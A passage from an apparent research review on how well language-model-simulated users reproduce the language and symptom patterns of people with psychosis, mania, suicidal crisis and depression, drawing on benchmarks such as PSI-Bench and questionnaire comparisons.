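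A classifier using three graph measures separated the two patient groups with 93.8% sensitivity and 93.7% specificity. Two standard symptom scales reached only 62.5% for both sensitivity and specificity. There were only 16 patients, so 93.8% means 15 were classified correctly. Mota and colleagues had also chosen the measures that best separated these same patients, so accuracy would probably be lower with new patients. All the patients were on medication and past the acute phase of their psychosis, so they are an imperfect model for a simulated user at the height of an episode.

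The manic patients also spoke more. Longer reports reuse common words such as "I" more often, whoever is speaking, so the number of nodes per word falls as a text grows. Dividing by the word count therefore does not make long and short reports comparable.

In a larger study, *Graph analysis of dream reports is especially informative about psychosis*, Mota, Furtado and colleagues (2014) dealt with this by computing graphs in moving windows of fixed length, for instance 30 words. They recorded 20 people with schizophrenia, 20 with bipolar I disorder and 20 healthy people. The graphs of the bipolar group's dream reports were less connected than those of the healthy group. But the two groups' graphs did not differ when participants described what they had done before falling asleep.

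Even with the dream reports included, graph measures separated bipolar from healthy speakers only moderately well. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.72, meaning the classifier would score a randomly chosen bipolar patient above a randomly chosen healthy person 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bipolar patients were not selected for being manic at the time, and chatbot users mostly write about waking life, so these results don't provide a target graph value for a simulated manic user.

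### Messages, typing and time of day

Phones record how people with bipolar disorder communicate outside the clinic, but researchers have mostly collected counts and timings rather than the text of messages. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of data that phones and wearable devices collect in the background. Most of the studies had 50 or fewer participants.

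Several of these studies found that people send more texts when they have more manic symptoms. One followed only 13 outpatients, but larger studies by Maria Faurholt-Jepsen's group found the same. However, a year-long study found no measure of phone contact that reliably distinguished manic episodes from stable mood. An increase in texting is plausible and fits the clinical picture of mania, but nobody has established how many more messages a manic person sends.

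Faurholt-Jepsen's group also found that people in manic episodes received shorter texts. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* (2025) lists the same finding. This marker is in other people's messages, which in a chatbot test come from the target chatbot, so changing the simulated user's style could not reproduce it directly.

Studies conflict on whether backspacing increases or decreases with manic symptoms. In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates and Their Associations With Symptoms* (2024), which followed 128 adults for up to four weeks, the people who used backspace most had higher mania ratings than those who used it least. A smaller study in the review by Kutcher and colleagues found less backspacing with more manic symptoms. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (2022)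 explains heavy backspacing in mania as a failure to hold back errors, which applies only if the first result is right. The recipient sees only the corrected message in either case.

Typing rhythm may differ in bipolar disorder even outside mood episodes. In *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata* (2025), 18 people with the disorder typed more irregularly than 12 healthy people, by 1.28 standard deviations. The study compared people with and without the disorder, so it does not show how typing changes when a person becomes manic.

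The evidence on time of day comes mainly from sleep studies. Kutcher and colleagues describe a study in which people slept less and woke earlier on days with more manic symptoms. In another study, of 111 patients, a model used wristband sleep data to predict next-day manic episodes with an AUC of 0.98, and an earlier sleep–wake cycle was one of the signs. It is reasonable to infer that manic users write at unusual hours, but sleep data do not show when they use a chatbot. *Early Detection of Mental Health Crises through Artifical-Intelligence-Powered Social Media Analysis* (2024) reports more late-night posting before crises, but it groups several kinds of crisis together.

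### Signs of mania that text cannot carry

Some of the best results in this field depend on the sound of speech. In one study of 28 outpatients, software that analysed their voices on ordinary phone calls recognised manic or mixed states with an AUC of 0.89. Mania does not always produce the loud, fast speech usually associated with it. Zaher and colleagues describe a study of 51 patients in which men's speech became louder and faster with more severe mania, while women's became quieter and lower in pitch.

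A text-only simulation can carry only part of each sign:

| Sign of mania | What a message can show | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured speech | Length | Speed, loudness and talking over the other person |
| Flight of ideas | Changes of subject and returns to earlier ones | How quickly the changes come |
| Clanging | Rhymes and puns | Stress and rhythm |
| Distractibility | Remarks about something outside the conversation | A real distraction, unless the test supplies one |
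| More contact and less sleep | Whatever the user says about them | The number and timing of messages |

Pressured speech is the sign of mania that is most lost in a simulated text chat, because a manic speaker is hard to interrupt and strictly alternating messages don't allow interruptions. Test designers could restore some of the timing by adding timestamps and letting the simulated user send several messages before the chatbot replies. They would have no established values to match, though, since the phone studies disagree about how much message volume changes.

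Typed text from manic patients would be a better target, but Zaher and colleagues reasonably excluded written reports and social media posts from their review of speech because writers may have edited them. Their evidence on derailment, repetition and grammatical errors, the most useful signs for a text-only simulator, therefore comes from speech, where people cannot delete what they have just said.

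### Long-term suicide risk and the weeks before a disclosure

Much of the research on suicidal language, by contrast, uses text that people typed themselves, but the researchers often know little about the writers' clinical state.

*Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* (Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 66,786 Reddit posts by 992 people who said they had borderline personality disorder. This condition, which is distinct from bipolar disorder, involves unstable emotions and relationships and a high risk of suicide. Software calculated the percentage of words in each post that fell into categories such as sadness or anger. Trained readers identified posts in which the writer disclosed suicidal thoughts, feelings or behaviour.

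The researchers first compared how often people disclosed recent suicidality with how they wrote in their other posts, excluding those about self-injury. People who disclosed more often used more first-person words such as "I" and "my" (correlation 0.16) and more absolutist words such as "always" and "never" (0.11). Both correlations are weak. The larger one accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people, so many frequent disclosers must use "I" no more than other people do.

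Next, the researchers followed 159 disclosures by 124 people, comparing posts from the three weeks before each one. The words that changed were not always the words that distinguished frequent disclosers:

| Word category | Correlation with frequency of recent disclosures | Change before a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion overall | 0.14 | No significant change |
| Anger | 0.13 | No significant change |
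| Sadness | 0.12 | Rose in the final week |
| Swearing | 0.11 | Rose in the final week |
| Anxiety | 0.05, not significant | Rose two weeks before and stayed high |

Anger words help identify people who are often suicidal, but in these data they do not indicate when those people are suicidal. Anxiety words do roughly the reverse. A profile writer who gave a simulated user every marker in the table at once would mix a person's long-term traits with signs of a bad two weeks.

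The changes are also too small to see in one conversation. Sadness words rose by 0.19 percentage points in the final week, or about one extra word in every 500, and a simulated user who writes ten 20-word messages produces only 200 words. Researchers would have to pool many conversations to check this marker. A simulated user who mentions sadness in every message would greatly exaggerate the increase.

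Most of the recent disclosures concerned suicidal thoughts and feelings rather than attempts, and the writers chose to share them on a forum, so the 159 cases can't be counted as 159 suicidal crises. Suicidal thoughts are often long-lasting in borderline personality disorder, so applying these patterns to someone in a first crisis is an inference.

Findings differ on which words matter. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (2026), a review of smartphone and sensor research, reports that rising anger and falling positive emotion distinguished suicide attempts from lower-risk states. Entwistle and colleagues found neither change before disclosures. This may be because attempts differ from disclosures, which would be another reason not to treat all suicidal users alike.

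The evidence for first-person words as a short-term sign is equally unsettled. *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?* (2019) describes earlier work in which greater self-focus and poor interaction with other forum members preceded a shift towards voicing suicidal thoughts. The smartphone review reports that self-focused language did not reliably separate risk states in some analyses. *Multimodal observable cues* also identifies more first-person language as the most consistent word marker of depression. A simulated user who often writes "I" may therefore resemble a depressed person but not one in crisis.

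### Changes within a week

Weekly averages also hide changes that happen within a week. Suppose someone writes 100 words a day and uses one sadness word each day, except on one terrible evening, when they use five. The week's total is 11 sadness words in 700, or 1.6%. Someone who spreads the same four extra words over several days gets the same score. If distress peaks for an evening and eases by morning, these two people could be in very different states when they talk to a chatbot that evening, despite their identical weekly scores.

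Even at this coarse scale, language changes unevenly. In the study by Entwistle and colleagues, swearing fell in the week after a disclosure, rose sharply the next week, then fell again. Sadness immediately returned to its earlier level, while anxiety eased only partly. *Early Detection of Mental Health Crises* reports sudden swings between positive and negative language over short periods, though mainly before manic or mixed episodes. A simulated user whose despair deepens steadily from the first message to the last changes more regularly than these data show. The data also lack the hourly detail that a better simulation would need.

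### Denial, indirectness and brevity

Word counts work best when people write about how they feel. Many people at risk do not, and Galynker and colleagues noted in arguing for their crisis syndrome that denial is common even shortly before a suicide. An invented message such as "Who looks after a dog when there's nobody left to do it?" contains no sadness words, absolutist words or "I", so a word-counting program would score it as unremarkable, even though a worried friend might understand it at once.

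*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression Using Natural Language* (2023) illustrates how difficult denial is to measure. Clinicians used a standard question about suicide to assess patients' risk. They judged 236 people not suicidal, 56 at low risk and 13 at high risk. Function words, such as "the" and "of", made up 19% of the answers from people judged not suicidal, 42% in the low-risk group and 44% in the high-risk group.

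The likely explanation is that explaining a suicidal thought takes more function words than saying "no." The standard deviation in the first group, 22%, was larger than the average, which fits a mixture of bare denials and fuller answers. But because the clinicians judged risk from this question, they would have counted a patient who hid suicidal thoughts as not suicidal. The study can therefore describe the language of people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but it cannot separate honest denials from false ones.

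Short replies do not reliably indicate crisis either. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* (2021) compared recordings of veterans with and without suicidal thoughts. The recordings averaged 71 words, and the two groups did not differ significantly in word count, sentence length or use of emotion words. Suicidal veterans referred to family somewhat more often, but no language measure remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Online, *Early Detection of Mental Health Crises* links higher crisis risk to both large increases and large decreases in posting. A simulated user in crisis could therefore realistically write much less or much more than usual.

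### How firm the evidence is for each state

Measurements are most developed for psychosis, although nearly all of them come from speech. For mania, the clinical description is better established than the measurements. Different methods support wordiness, frequent changes of subject and returns to earlier topics as signs of mania, so a group of simulated manic users who all wrote brief, orderly messages on one subject would be a poor match. But the word and graph studies are small, and researchers have not settled how long manic messages are, how often they change subject or how often they contain rhymes. It would therefore be arbitrary to fail a simulator for missing a particular value on any of these.

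Suicidal crisis has the most typed text available for study but the weakest language markers. First-person words, absolutist words and negative emotion are typical of some people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but the correlations are small and the evidence on timing is conflicting. Simulated users should not be required to state suicidal intent, because so many people conceal it, and there is no consistent evidence that people in crisis write shorter messages. Researchers can still check whether a set of simulated users includes some who disclose suicidal thoughts, some who hint at them and some who deny them, but the studies here do not establish how many of each there should be.

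## Direct comparisons of simulated and human text

No known study applies the same language measures to simulated and human text for psychosis, mania or suicidal crisis. Researchers have made such comparisons for depression, anxiety and general distress, and for people who use chatbots for ordinary tasks. Applying their results to psychosis, mania or crisis is an inference, and it is safer for some faults in the simulation than for others. For example, a model that writes too much when it plays a job applicant will probably also write too much when it plays someone in a manic episode.

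### Fourteen simulators of depression

The most detailed comparison is PSI-Bench, the depression benchmark by Hoang and colleagues, who built 14 simulators by combining seven language models with two simulation frameworks. One framework, Patient-Ψ, gives the model a structured account of the patient's beliefs, emotions and behaviour, in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. The other, Roleplay-doh, turns experts' feedback into written principles and makes the model check its replies against them and revise. Each simulator received profiles extracted from human conversations, then talked with a language model acting as counsellor for up to 16 turns.

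The benchmark's human conversations are less clinical than its subject suggests. Of the 1,398 conversations, 923 are chats in which one crowdworker sought support from another. The others are transcripts of 308 counselling conversations and 167 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people decide to change. Hoang and colleagues describe the collection as crowd-sourced and acted. A mismatch therefore means that simulators differ from people who talk about low mood or act it, but not necessarily from patients.

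PSI-Bench covers five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the researchers measure | How they compare simulators with people |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Whether a message dwells on a problem, begins to reflect on it, shows change, or is filler | Divergence between the shares of each label, turn by turn |
| Emotional tone | Whether a message is negative, positive or neutral | The same divergence |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before the proportion of different words falls to 0.72 | Distance between the two distributions |
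| Length | Words per message and per sentence | Ratio of the averages |
| Depression markers | Absolutist words, low-mood words and hesitations | Differences in rate and in the share of messages with a marker |

For stage and tone, the distance between simulators and people is

d = (1/16) × Σ JSD(sᵢ, hᵢ)

where sᵢ and hᵢ are the shares of simulated and human messages with each label at turn i. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the shares are identical and highest when the two groups have no label in common. For lexical diversity, Hoang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other's. They then rescale it so that the worst simulator tested gets 0. A simulator's score on this dimension would therefore rise if someone added a worse one to the benchmark.

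People averaged 18 words per message and 9 per sentence, while the simulators averaged 64 to 319 words per message and 15 to 28 per sentence. The closest overall match, Llama 3.1 8B with Patient-Ψ, scored 62 out of 100 even though it averaged 142 words per message, nearly eight times the human average.

All but one of the simulators also used a wider vocabulary than people did. People averaged 66 on lexical diversity. Llama 3.1 8B with Patient-Ψ, the exception, averaged 58, and the other simulators ranged from 67 to 118. Scores varied far more among people (standard deviation 24) than among the simulated patients within each simulator (7 to 10).

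Part of that difference in spread may come from the data. The human figure pools three quite different collections, and each person wrote less text than each simulated user, which makes individual scores noisier. But *The Average Patient* reports a similar narrowing in answers to symptom questionnaires, which text length doesn't affect.

### Simulated patients recover too quickly

Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the real people in PSI-Bench were in the problem stage, while the simulated patients moved away from it by about turn 3. The simulated patients' tone was mostly negative at first and increasingly positive by turn 4. At any turn, 30% to 50% of real people wrote neutral messages, but simulated patients wrote almost nothing neutral or procedural after their first message.

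The counsellors may explain some of this. The people talked to other people, while the simulators talked to a language model that might offer solutions sooner. Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the benchmark with a second counsellor model, trained on preferences aligned with psychotherapists' judgements, but they did not test the simulators with a human counsellor.

In *Feel the Difference*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 76 cognitive behavioural therapy sessions from public video sites with dialogues written by language models, mostly about anxiety, self-esteem and relationships. They scored the emotional associations of words in a moving ten-word window and drew ten samples of synthetic dialogues. The emotional tone of real counsellors' words varied more than that of synthetic counsellors' words. For clients, the difference in variability was significant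 in six of the ten samples for arousal (how calm or agitated the words are) and in only one for pleasantness. The paper's main claim that real sessions are more emotionally variable therefore applies mainly to the counsellors.

Moving too soon from distress to hope is a different fault from varying too little. If simulated users with psychosis also do this, a ten-round test could contain two or three difficult rounds followed by seven easy ones. That inference is weaker for SIM-VAIL, which instructs its simulated users to keep trying to cause a safety failure.

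### Fewer depression markers, in more of the messages

In PSI-Bench, people used more depression markers per 1,000 tokens (roughly, words) than the simulators did, 23.6 compared with 5.6 to 22.3. But a smaller share of human messages contained a marker, 34% compared with about 50% to 93% of simulated messages.

Message length resolves it. If each word has probability p of being a marker, the probability that a message of n words contains at least one is

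1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one writer has a 3% chance per word and writes 15-word messages. The formula gives 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or 37% of messages. A second writer has half that chance, 1.5%, but writes 80-word messages, so the formula gives 1 − 0.985⁸⁰, or 70%.

The same formula comes close to the benchmark's actual figures:

| Who is writing | Markers per 1,000 tokens | Words per message | Messages with a marker, predicted | Messages with a marker, observed |
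|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6 | 18 | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Patient-Ψ | 9.2 | 64 | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Patient-Ψ | 17.0 | 142 | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Roleplay-doh | 6.6 | 319 | 88% | 90% |

Hoang and colleagues suggest that simulators repeatedly signal depression across many messages. That explanation is largely unnecessary, because the calculation shows that long messages would contain markers this often even if the markers occurred at random. If a developer shortened Qwen 2.5's messages to 18 words and its rate of markers per word stayed the same, it would no longer appear to overuse depression markers. About 15% of its messages would contain one, less than half the human figure.

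The low rate comes mostly from missing hesitations, which account for more than half of the shortfall in 13 of the 14 simulators. GPT-4.1 mini with Patient-Ψ used slightly more low-mood words than people did (4.6 against 4.2 per 1,000) but hardly any hesitations (0.9 against 11.0). About a third of the human conversations are transcripts of speech, and people hesitate aloud whether or not they are depressed, so some of this gap may reflect the difference between talking and typing.

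### Two simulated clients and real counselling chats

Client101 has a better human comparison, because real clients typed their side of the conversation. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to create two simulated clients, Alice with generalised anxiety disorder and Luke with depression. Mental health professionals held 15 typed sessions with Alice and 14 with Luke. The researchers used LIWC, software that counts words by category, such as family or sadness, to compare these with 42 anxiety-related and 47 depression-related sessions from an online counselling service.

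| Client | Significantly more than in real chats | Significantly less | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (anxiety) | Family, negative emotion | Negations | Sadness, personal pronouns, present focus, social words, anger |
| Luke (depression) | Negative emotion, feeling, health, illness | None | Sadness, anxiety, mental health words, first-person pronouns, discrepancy words such as "should" |

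Several of these gaps come from the profiles. Alice's profile mentioned worries about her mother and children, and Luke's mentioned an ankle injury. Each character kept returning to those subjects when a therapist asked what to discuss. The fifteen sessions with Alice all involve the same invented person, so they cannot show how simulated anxious clients differ from one another.

The shortage of negations probably has a more general cause. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues observe that real clients sometimes refuse a therapist's suggestion, whereas the chatbot playing the client consistently complied. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that model-written dialogue in general contains fewer negations and words of disagreement than human dialogue. If simulated users with psychosis also rarely disagree, they may accept a chatbot's gentle challenge far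 more readily than real users would.

Simulated and human text may still differ in the categories where Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues found no significant difference. They planned the study to detect large differences, of 0.8 standard deviations, but then applied a stricter threshold because they ran several tests. With 14 simulated and 47 human sessions, a difference in the sample had to reach about 0.88 standard deviations to pass that threshold, so the study would have missed a true difference of 0.8 about 60% of the time. Alonso-Sánchez and colleagues found that word similarity differed between acutely psychotic patients and healthy speakers by about 0.7 of the patients' standard deviation, so a comparison this small could miss a mismatch as large as the effect of the illness.

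Showing that simulated and human text are equivalent requires a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If the margin is 0.3 standard deviations and there is no true difference, they would need about 190 simulated and 190 human sessions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues leave equivalence testing to future work.

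### Faults that appear without any illness

Studies of simulators with no illness to portray help separate poor simulation of illness from poor simulation of people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, from travel planning to cybersecurity, including 62 conversations about mental health. It summarised the task in each one and had seven simulators attempt the same task with a chatbot. Six were general-purpose models instructed to act as a user, and the seventh, UserLM, had been trained on real users' messages.

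Two of their measures line up with PSI-Bench. Dividing average words per conversation by average turns gives an approximate message length:

| Measure | Real users, ordinary tasks | Six instructed simulators, ordinary tasks | People in PSI-Bench | Simulated depressed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | about 21 | about 60 to 300 | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Lexical diversity, all messages pooled | 59.0 | 112 to 153 | 57.5 | 57 to 118 |

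The two human groups are nearly the same on both measures, and the simulators exceed the human message length by similar amounts. Overly long messages are therefore a general fault of instructed simulators, as is an overly rich vocabulary for most models. Neither is strong evidence of how well a model portrays depression.

Liu and colleagues also found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback, disclosed more about themselves and mostly made fewer language errors. The rapid recovery in PSI-Bench may reflect the same agreeableness in a therapeutic setting. UserLM came closer to real users on most measures, including feedback and errors. Its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the test conversations, and the researchers made it retry any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which gave it some advantage. Even so, its results suggest that these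 faults come partly from how developers build simulators.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human and 1,856 simulated conversations about trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked through a task step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. In a harm test, a simulated user with the same habit might present a whole delusional system in the first message, whereas a real person might begin with one odd coincidence.

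The emotion that simulated users express seems to depend more on their role. In Liu and colleagues' ordinary tasks they often expressed joy, whereas Alice and Luke used more negative-emotion words than real clients. In *VicSim* (2025), simulated victims describing their situation over successive replies used an average of 0.27 negative words, compared with 0.17 for real users, and twice as many positive words as real users. These results are consistent with language models exaggerating whatever feeling the scenario suggests.

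The clearest sign of overplayed illness comes from a study of general distress. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people with profiles from a US health survey. They counted how many of 21 personal attributes came up in each conversation. The averages were almost identical, at 9.03 for simulated users and 9.11 for people in counselling transcripts. But 17 of the 21 attributes came up at significantly different rates:

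| Attribute | Simulated conversations | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Past or present mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

Although their instructions told them to treat personal information as private, the simulated users talked about symptoms and left out the incidental details that people let slip. The human transcripts come from HOPE, one of the collections in PSI-Bench. Wang, Keedy and colleagues call them real counselling sessions, while Hoang and colleagues include them in a collection they describe as crowd-sourced and acted. Clients in counselling also answer different questions from chatbot users, which could account for some of the gaps. Still, a 59-percentage-point difference in how often depression severity comes up is hard to attribute to the setting alone.

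### Imitating people who write about delusions

The nearest thing to a comparison for psychosis uses Reddit posts. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,166 people with at least 100 posts each across forums such as r/Paranoia and r/HearingVoicesNetwork. They matched this group by posting volume, word categories and topics with people who posted about subjects such as cooking and physics. To create a simulated user (SimUser), they gave GPT-5-nano five of a person's posts and told it to reply in the same style in one to three sentences. That limit avoids the very long messages that other simulators produce.

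The forums are a rough proxy for psychosis because nobody checked posters' diagnoses, and some of the forums are about depersonalisation (feeling unreal or detached from oneself) or absorbing daydreams, neither of which is psychosis.

To check the imitation, Shimgekar and colleagues calculated how often each SimUser used each LIWC word category and correlated that profile with the real author's. The correlations averaged 0.75 to 0.80 across the matched groups, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for correlations with a randomly chosen person from the same group. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) similarly compares what each real counselling client said next with the reply simulated for that client and with a reply simulated for someone else.

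This check shows that SimUsers pick up something individual, but it lacks an upper benchmark. Even strangers correlate above 0.6, presumably because everyone uses many pronouns and few swear words. The missing benchmark is the correlation between two batches of one person's own posts. If it were 0.80, the imitation would be nearly as good as possible on this measure, but if it were 0.95, the imitation would be missing a lot. The real text also consists of forum posts, so the check cannot show how these people would write to a chatbot.

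Each SimUser then talked for 34 turns to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a Qwen model of similar size, or GPT-5. The researchers scored the conversations from 0 to 1 with DelusionScore, a classifier that estimates how much a text resembles posts from the delusion-related forums. SimUsers based on those forums averaged 0.72 to 0.75, and their scores rose by about 0.02 per turn. The comparison group averaged 0.37 to 0.38, and its scores fell slightly.

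DelusionScore partly measures subject matter. When two annotators read 100 of the posts, their labels agreed with the forum of origin 80% of the time. Scores also rose in conversations about astrology, climate and fictional stories, which need not involve delusions. A rising score could mean a belief is becoming more entrenched or the conversation is moving toward the forum's usual topics.

In a further experiment, the chatbot received the SimUser's current DelusionScore at every turn. It then avoided encouraging delusional interpretations, and the scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. So the increase was not inevitable but depended on the chatbot's replies. A real person would probably be harder to influence, since delusions resist contrary evidence. A SimUser whose delusional language fades as soon as the chatbot becomes cautious may simply be as compliant as Alice. Shimgekar and colleagues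 had no real chatbot conversations from the same people to compare with their simulations, which they describe as stress tests.

### The missing comparisons

For psychosis, speech data from patients are available for comparison, but no published study seems to have applied the procedure that Nikzad and colleagues used on patients to a simulated user's text. Researchers could start inexpensively by giving simulated patients the interview and question-guessing test that Nenchev and colleagues used. A full comparison would need typed chatbot messages from people whom clinicians had assessed at about the same time.

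Language models can produce text that resembles formal thought disorder. In *Theory-Driven Analysis of Natural Language Processing Measures of Thought Disorder*, Fradkin, Nour and Dolan (2023) generated such text by disturbing GPT-2's internal computations. They wanted to find out what the language measures detect, and did not have the model simulate a user. In harm tests, a model simulating a user typically gets only a description of a person, and nobody has measured whether that is enough to produce text like this.

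Posts by people in suicidal crisis are available, but simulated ones are scarce, partly by choice. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) simulates resistant and withdrawn help-seekers but leaves out crises for safety and ethical reasons. In *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings* (2026), Moëll and Sand Aronsson had Gemini 2.5 write 351 first-person accounts of depression, some with suicidal thoughts, and used no human text. A simple statistical model predicted the assigned depression scores with an R² of 0.92 and identified suicidal thoughts almost perfectly. The researchers caution that real accounts are probably messier. People who conceal their intent would be harder to classify.

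The phone studies of mania rarely captured what people wrote, and no simulator study includes a human group in a manic episode. A general human baseline would not be an adequate substitute. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) breaks down simulated patients' emotions by disorder but compares every disorder with the same pooled human figures, so it cannot show whether the differences between disorders are realistic.

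Comparisons of real and simulated mania also need text from users who are well. Suppose real users write 20 words per message when well and 30 when manic, while a simulator writes 120 in either role. Its manic messages would seem suitably wordy, even though it had changed nothing to portray mania. A second simulator that wrote 120 words when well and 180 when manic would reproduce the 50% increase, but its messages would be six times too long. Distinguishing these simulators requires text from both real and simulated users, when manic and when well.

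## Symptom patterns across simulated and real populations

Comparing text shows how simulated users write, but not which symptoms they have. Two people with equally severe depression may share few symptoms. One might sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. Researchers can compare these symptom patterns by having a model fill in the same questionnaires that thousands of people have completed. The questionnaires compared so far cover depression, anxiety, trauma, physical complaints, obsessions and eating disorders, so any conclusions about psychosis or mania are inferences.

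### Simulated populations score too high

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models answer the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on self-harm. The models played members of 120 groups, each a combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model filled in the form 30 times per group with each of two prompt styles, for a total of 28,800 forms. Keough instructed the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group, then compared the results with NHANES, a US federal health survey.

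The simulated patients' individual forms looked sound. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of those with elevated scores met that rule. But the simulated population was too ill overall. Every group with a survey benchmark scored 2.8 to 5.5 points above its benchmark on a 24-point scale, and 18.2% of simulated people reached the usual treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of US adults.

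The choice of comparison data explains some of the excess. The largest gap, 5.5 points, was for low-income personas, whose profiles also mentioned Medicaid. It shrinks to 4.2 points when the comparison group is also on Medicaid. Depression scores in the survey have also risen, so using the most recent data would narrow each gap by roughly another point, but would not close any of them.

The models also did not reliably reproduce differences between groups. Black adults scored slightly higher than white adults in the survey (3.24 against 2.91). Two models shrank that difference, and the other two flattened or reversed it. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* reports a similar problem with gender on another depression scale, where simulated answers differed between men and women in ways that did not match human data.

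Keough also found that a third of simulated patients changed severity category between two runs of the same prompt. A patient's total can rise or fall while the mix of symptoms stays the same, so these changes don't show that the mix varied. Keough draws no conclusion about whether simulated people vary as much as real ones, because repeated answers to one fixed profile can't reproduce the differences between people.

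Answers from simulated patients can pass a standard check of questionnaire quality even when all the patients have the same pattern of symptoms. *The Average Patient* describes a workshop paper by Shen and Han, *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients* (2026), in which four open-weight models answered depression and anxiety questionnaires with high internal consistency, meaning that the items rose and fell together from one form to the next. This is normally a good sign. But if one simulated patient answers 1 to every item, the next 2 and the next 3, their answers are perfectly consistent, and they all have the same symptoms in the same proportions. Shen and Han found that most PHQ-9 items did not work in the models' answers as they do in people's.

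### Comparing patients who have the same total

*The Average Patient* compares simulated forms only with real forms that have the same total score. Otherwise, differences in severity would obscure other differences, since a person with a total of 6 and a person with a total of 24 must differ on many items. High totals also leave little room for variation. Only one set of PHQ-9 answers adds up to 27 and only nine add up to 26, so a simulator that made everyone extremely ill would look uniform simply because so few combinations are possible.

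The researchers had 17 models complete eight questionnaires. In most runs, the model received a one-line profile naming a condition and one of four severities. The answers from real people came from eight samples, including 41,714 adults in NHANES and 2,359 older patients in a depression trial in rural China.

Their hypothesis is that a model with only such a profile answers each item at the level typical of the named condition and severity. For depression, that would mean answering 1 to everything for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The totals provide a rough test:

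| Severity in the profile | Official PHQ-9 band | Total the hypothesis predicts | Median total across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | none | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The prediction is close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild depression. Some of the overshoot might occur because a model reads "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually starts at a total score of 10. But two models also scored above the mild band on 94% and 98% of forms when the profile described only a mild effect on daily life and named no illness.

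The researchers express the limit on how much simulated patients can differ as an information budget:

H(answers) ≤ I(profile; answers) + Σ H(answer to item k | profile)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, and I is the information about the profile that the answers contain. A question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits of entropy, and one that always gets the same answer has none. Since four severity labels carry at most 2 bits, nearly all the variety must come from randomness in individual answers.

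The models' answers varied little. Their entropy averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits per item, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same totals. For the most random model, nine items at 0.73 bits come to about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely completed forms for each label, or fewer than 400 across four labels. The same calculation gives about 1,300 to 12,500 forms for real people at one severity level.

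### Everyone has every symptom

The main PHQ-9 comparison covers total scores from 15 to 24. In that range, simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms on 99% to 100% of forms, while 47% to 60% of real people with the same totals did. The models spread points across the whole list instead of concentrating them in some symptoms.

GPT-5.2's answers were the most uniform. Two of its completed questionnaires with the same total score differed by an average of 0.83 points, summed over the nine items, compared with 7.11 points for two real people with the same total. Across the questionnaires and models, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real ones.

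Most of the real answers come from general surveys, but the models do not seem to resemble clinical patients any better than they resemble the public. In the Chinese trial, 2.5% of patients reported all nine symptoms, compared with 5.0% of survey respondents with the same total scores, so the patients were further from the models than the survey respondents were.

Adding randomness does not solve the problem, because real symptoms come in groups. Among people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired. The models did not reproduce that link, and when the researchers added random noise until the simulated forms varied as much as real ones, the relationships between symptoms became even less realistic.

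The models under-reported some symptoms. On a list of physical complaints, they reported fainting spells on 21% of forms, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. They also under-reported hoarding on a questionnaire about obsessive-compulsive symptoms. This still fits the hypothesis if the typical level for an unusual symptom is zero. A simulated group may therefore show textbook symptoms far too often and unusual ones far too rarely.

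### People who fake an illness

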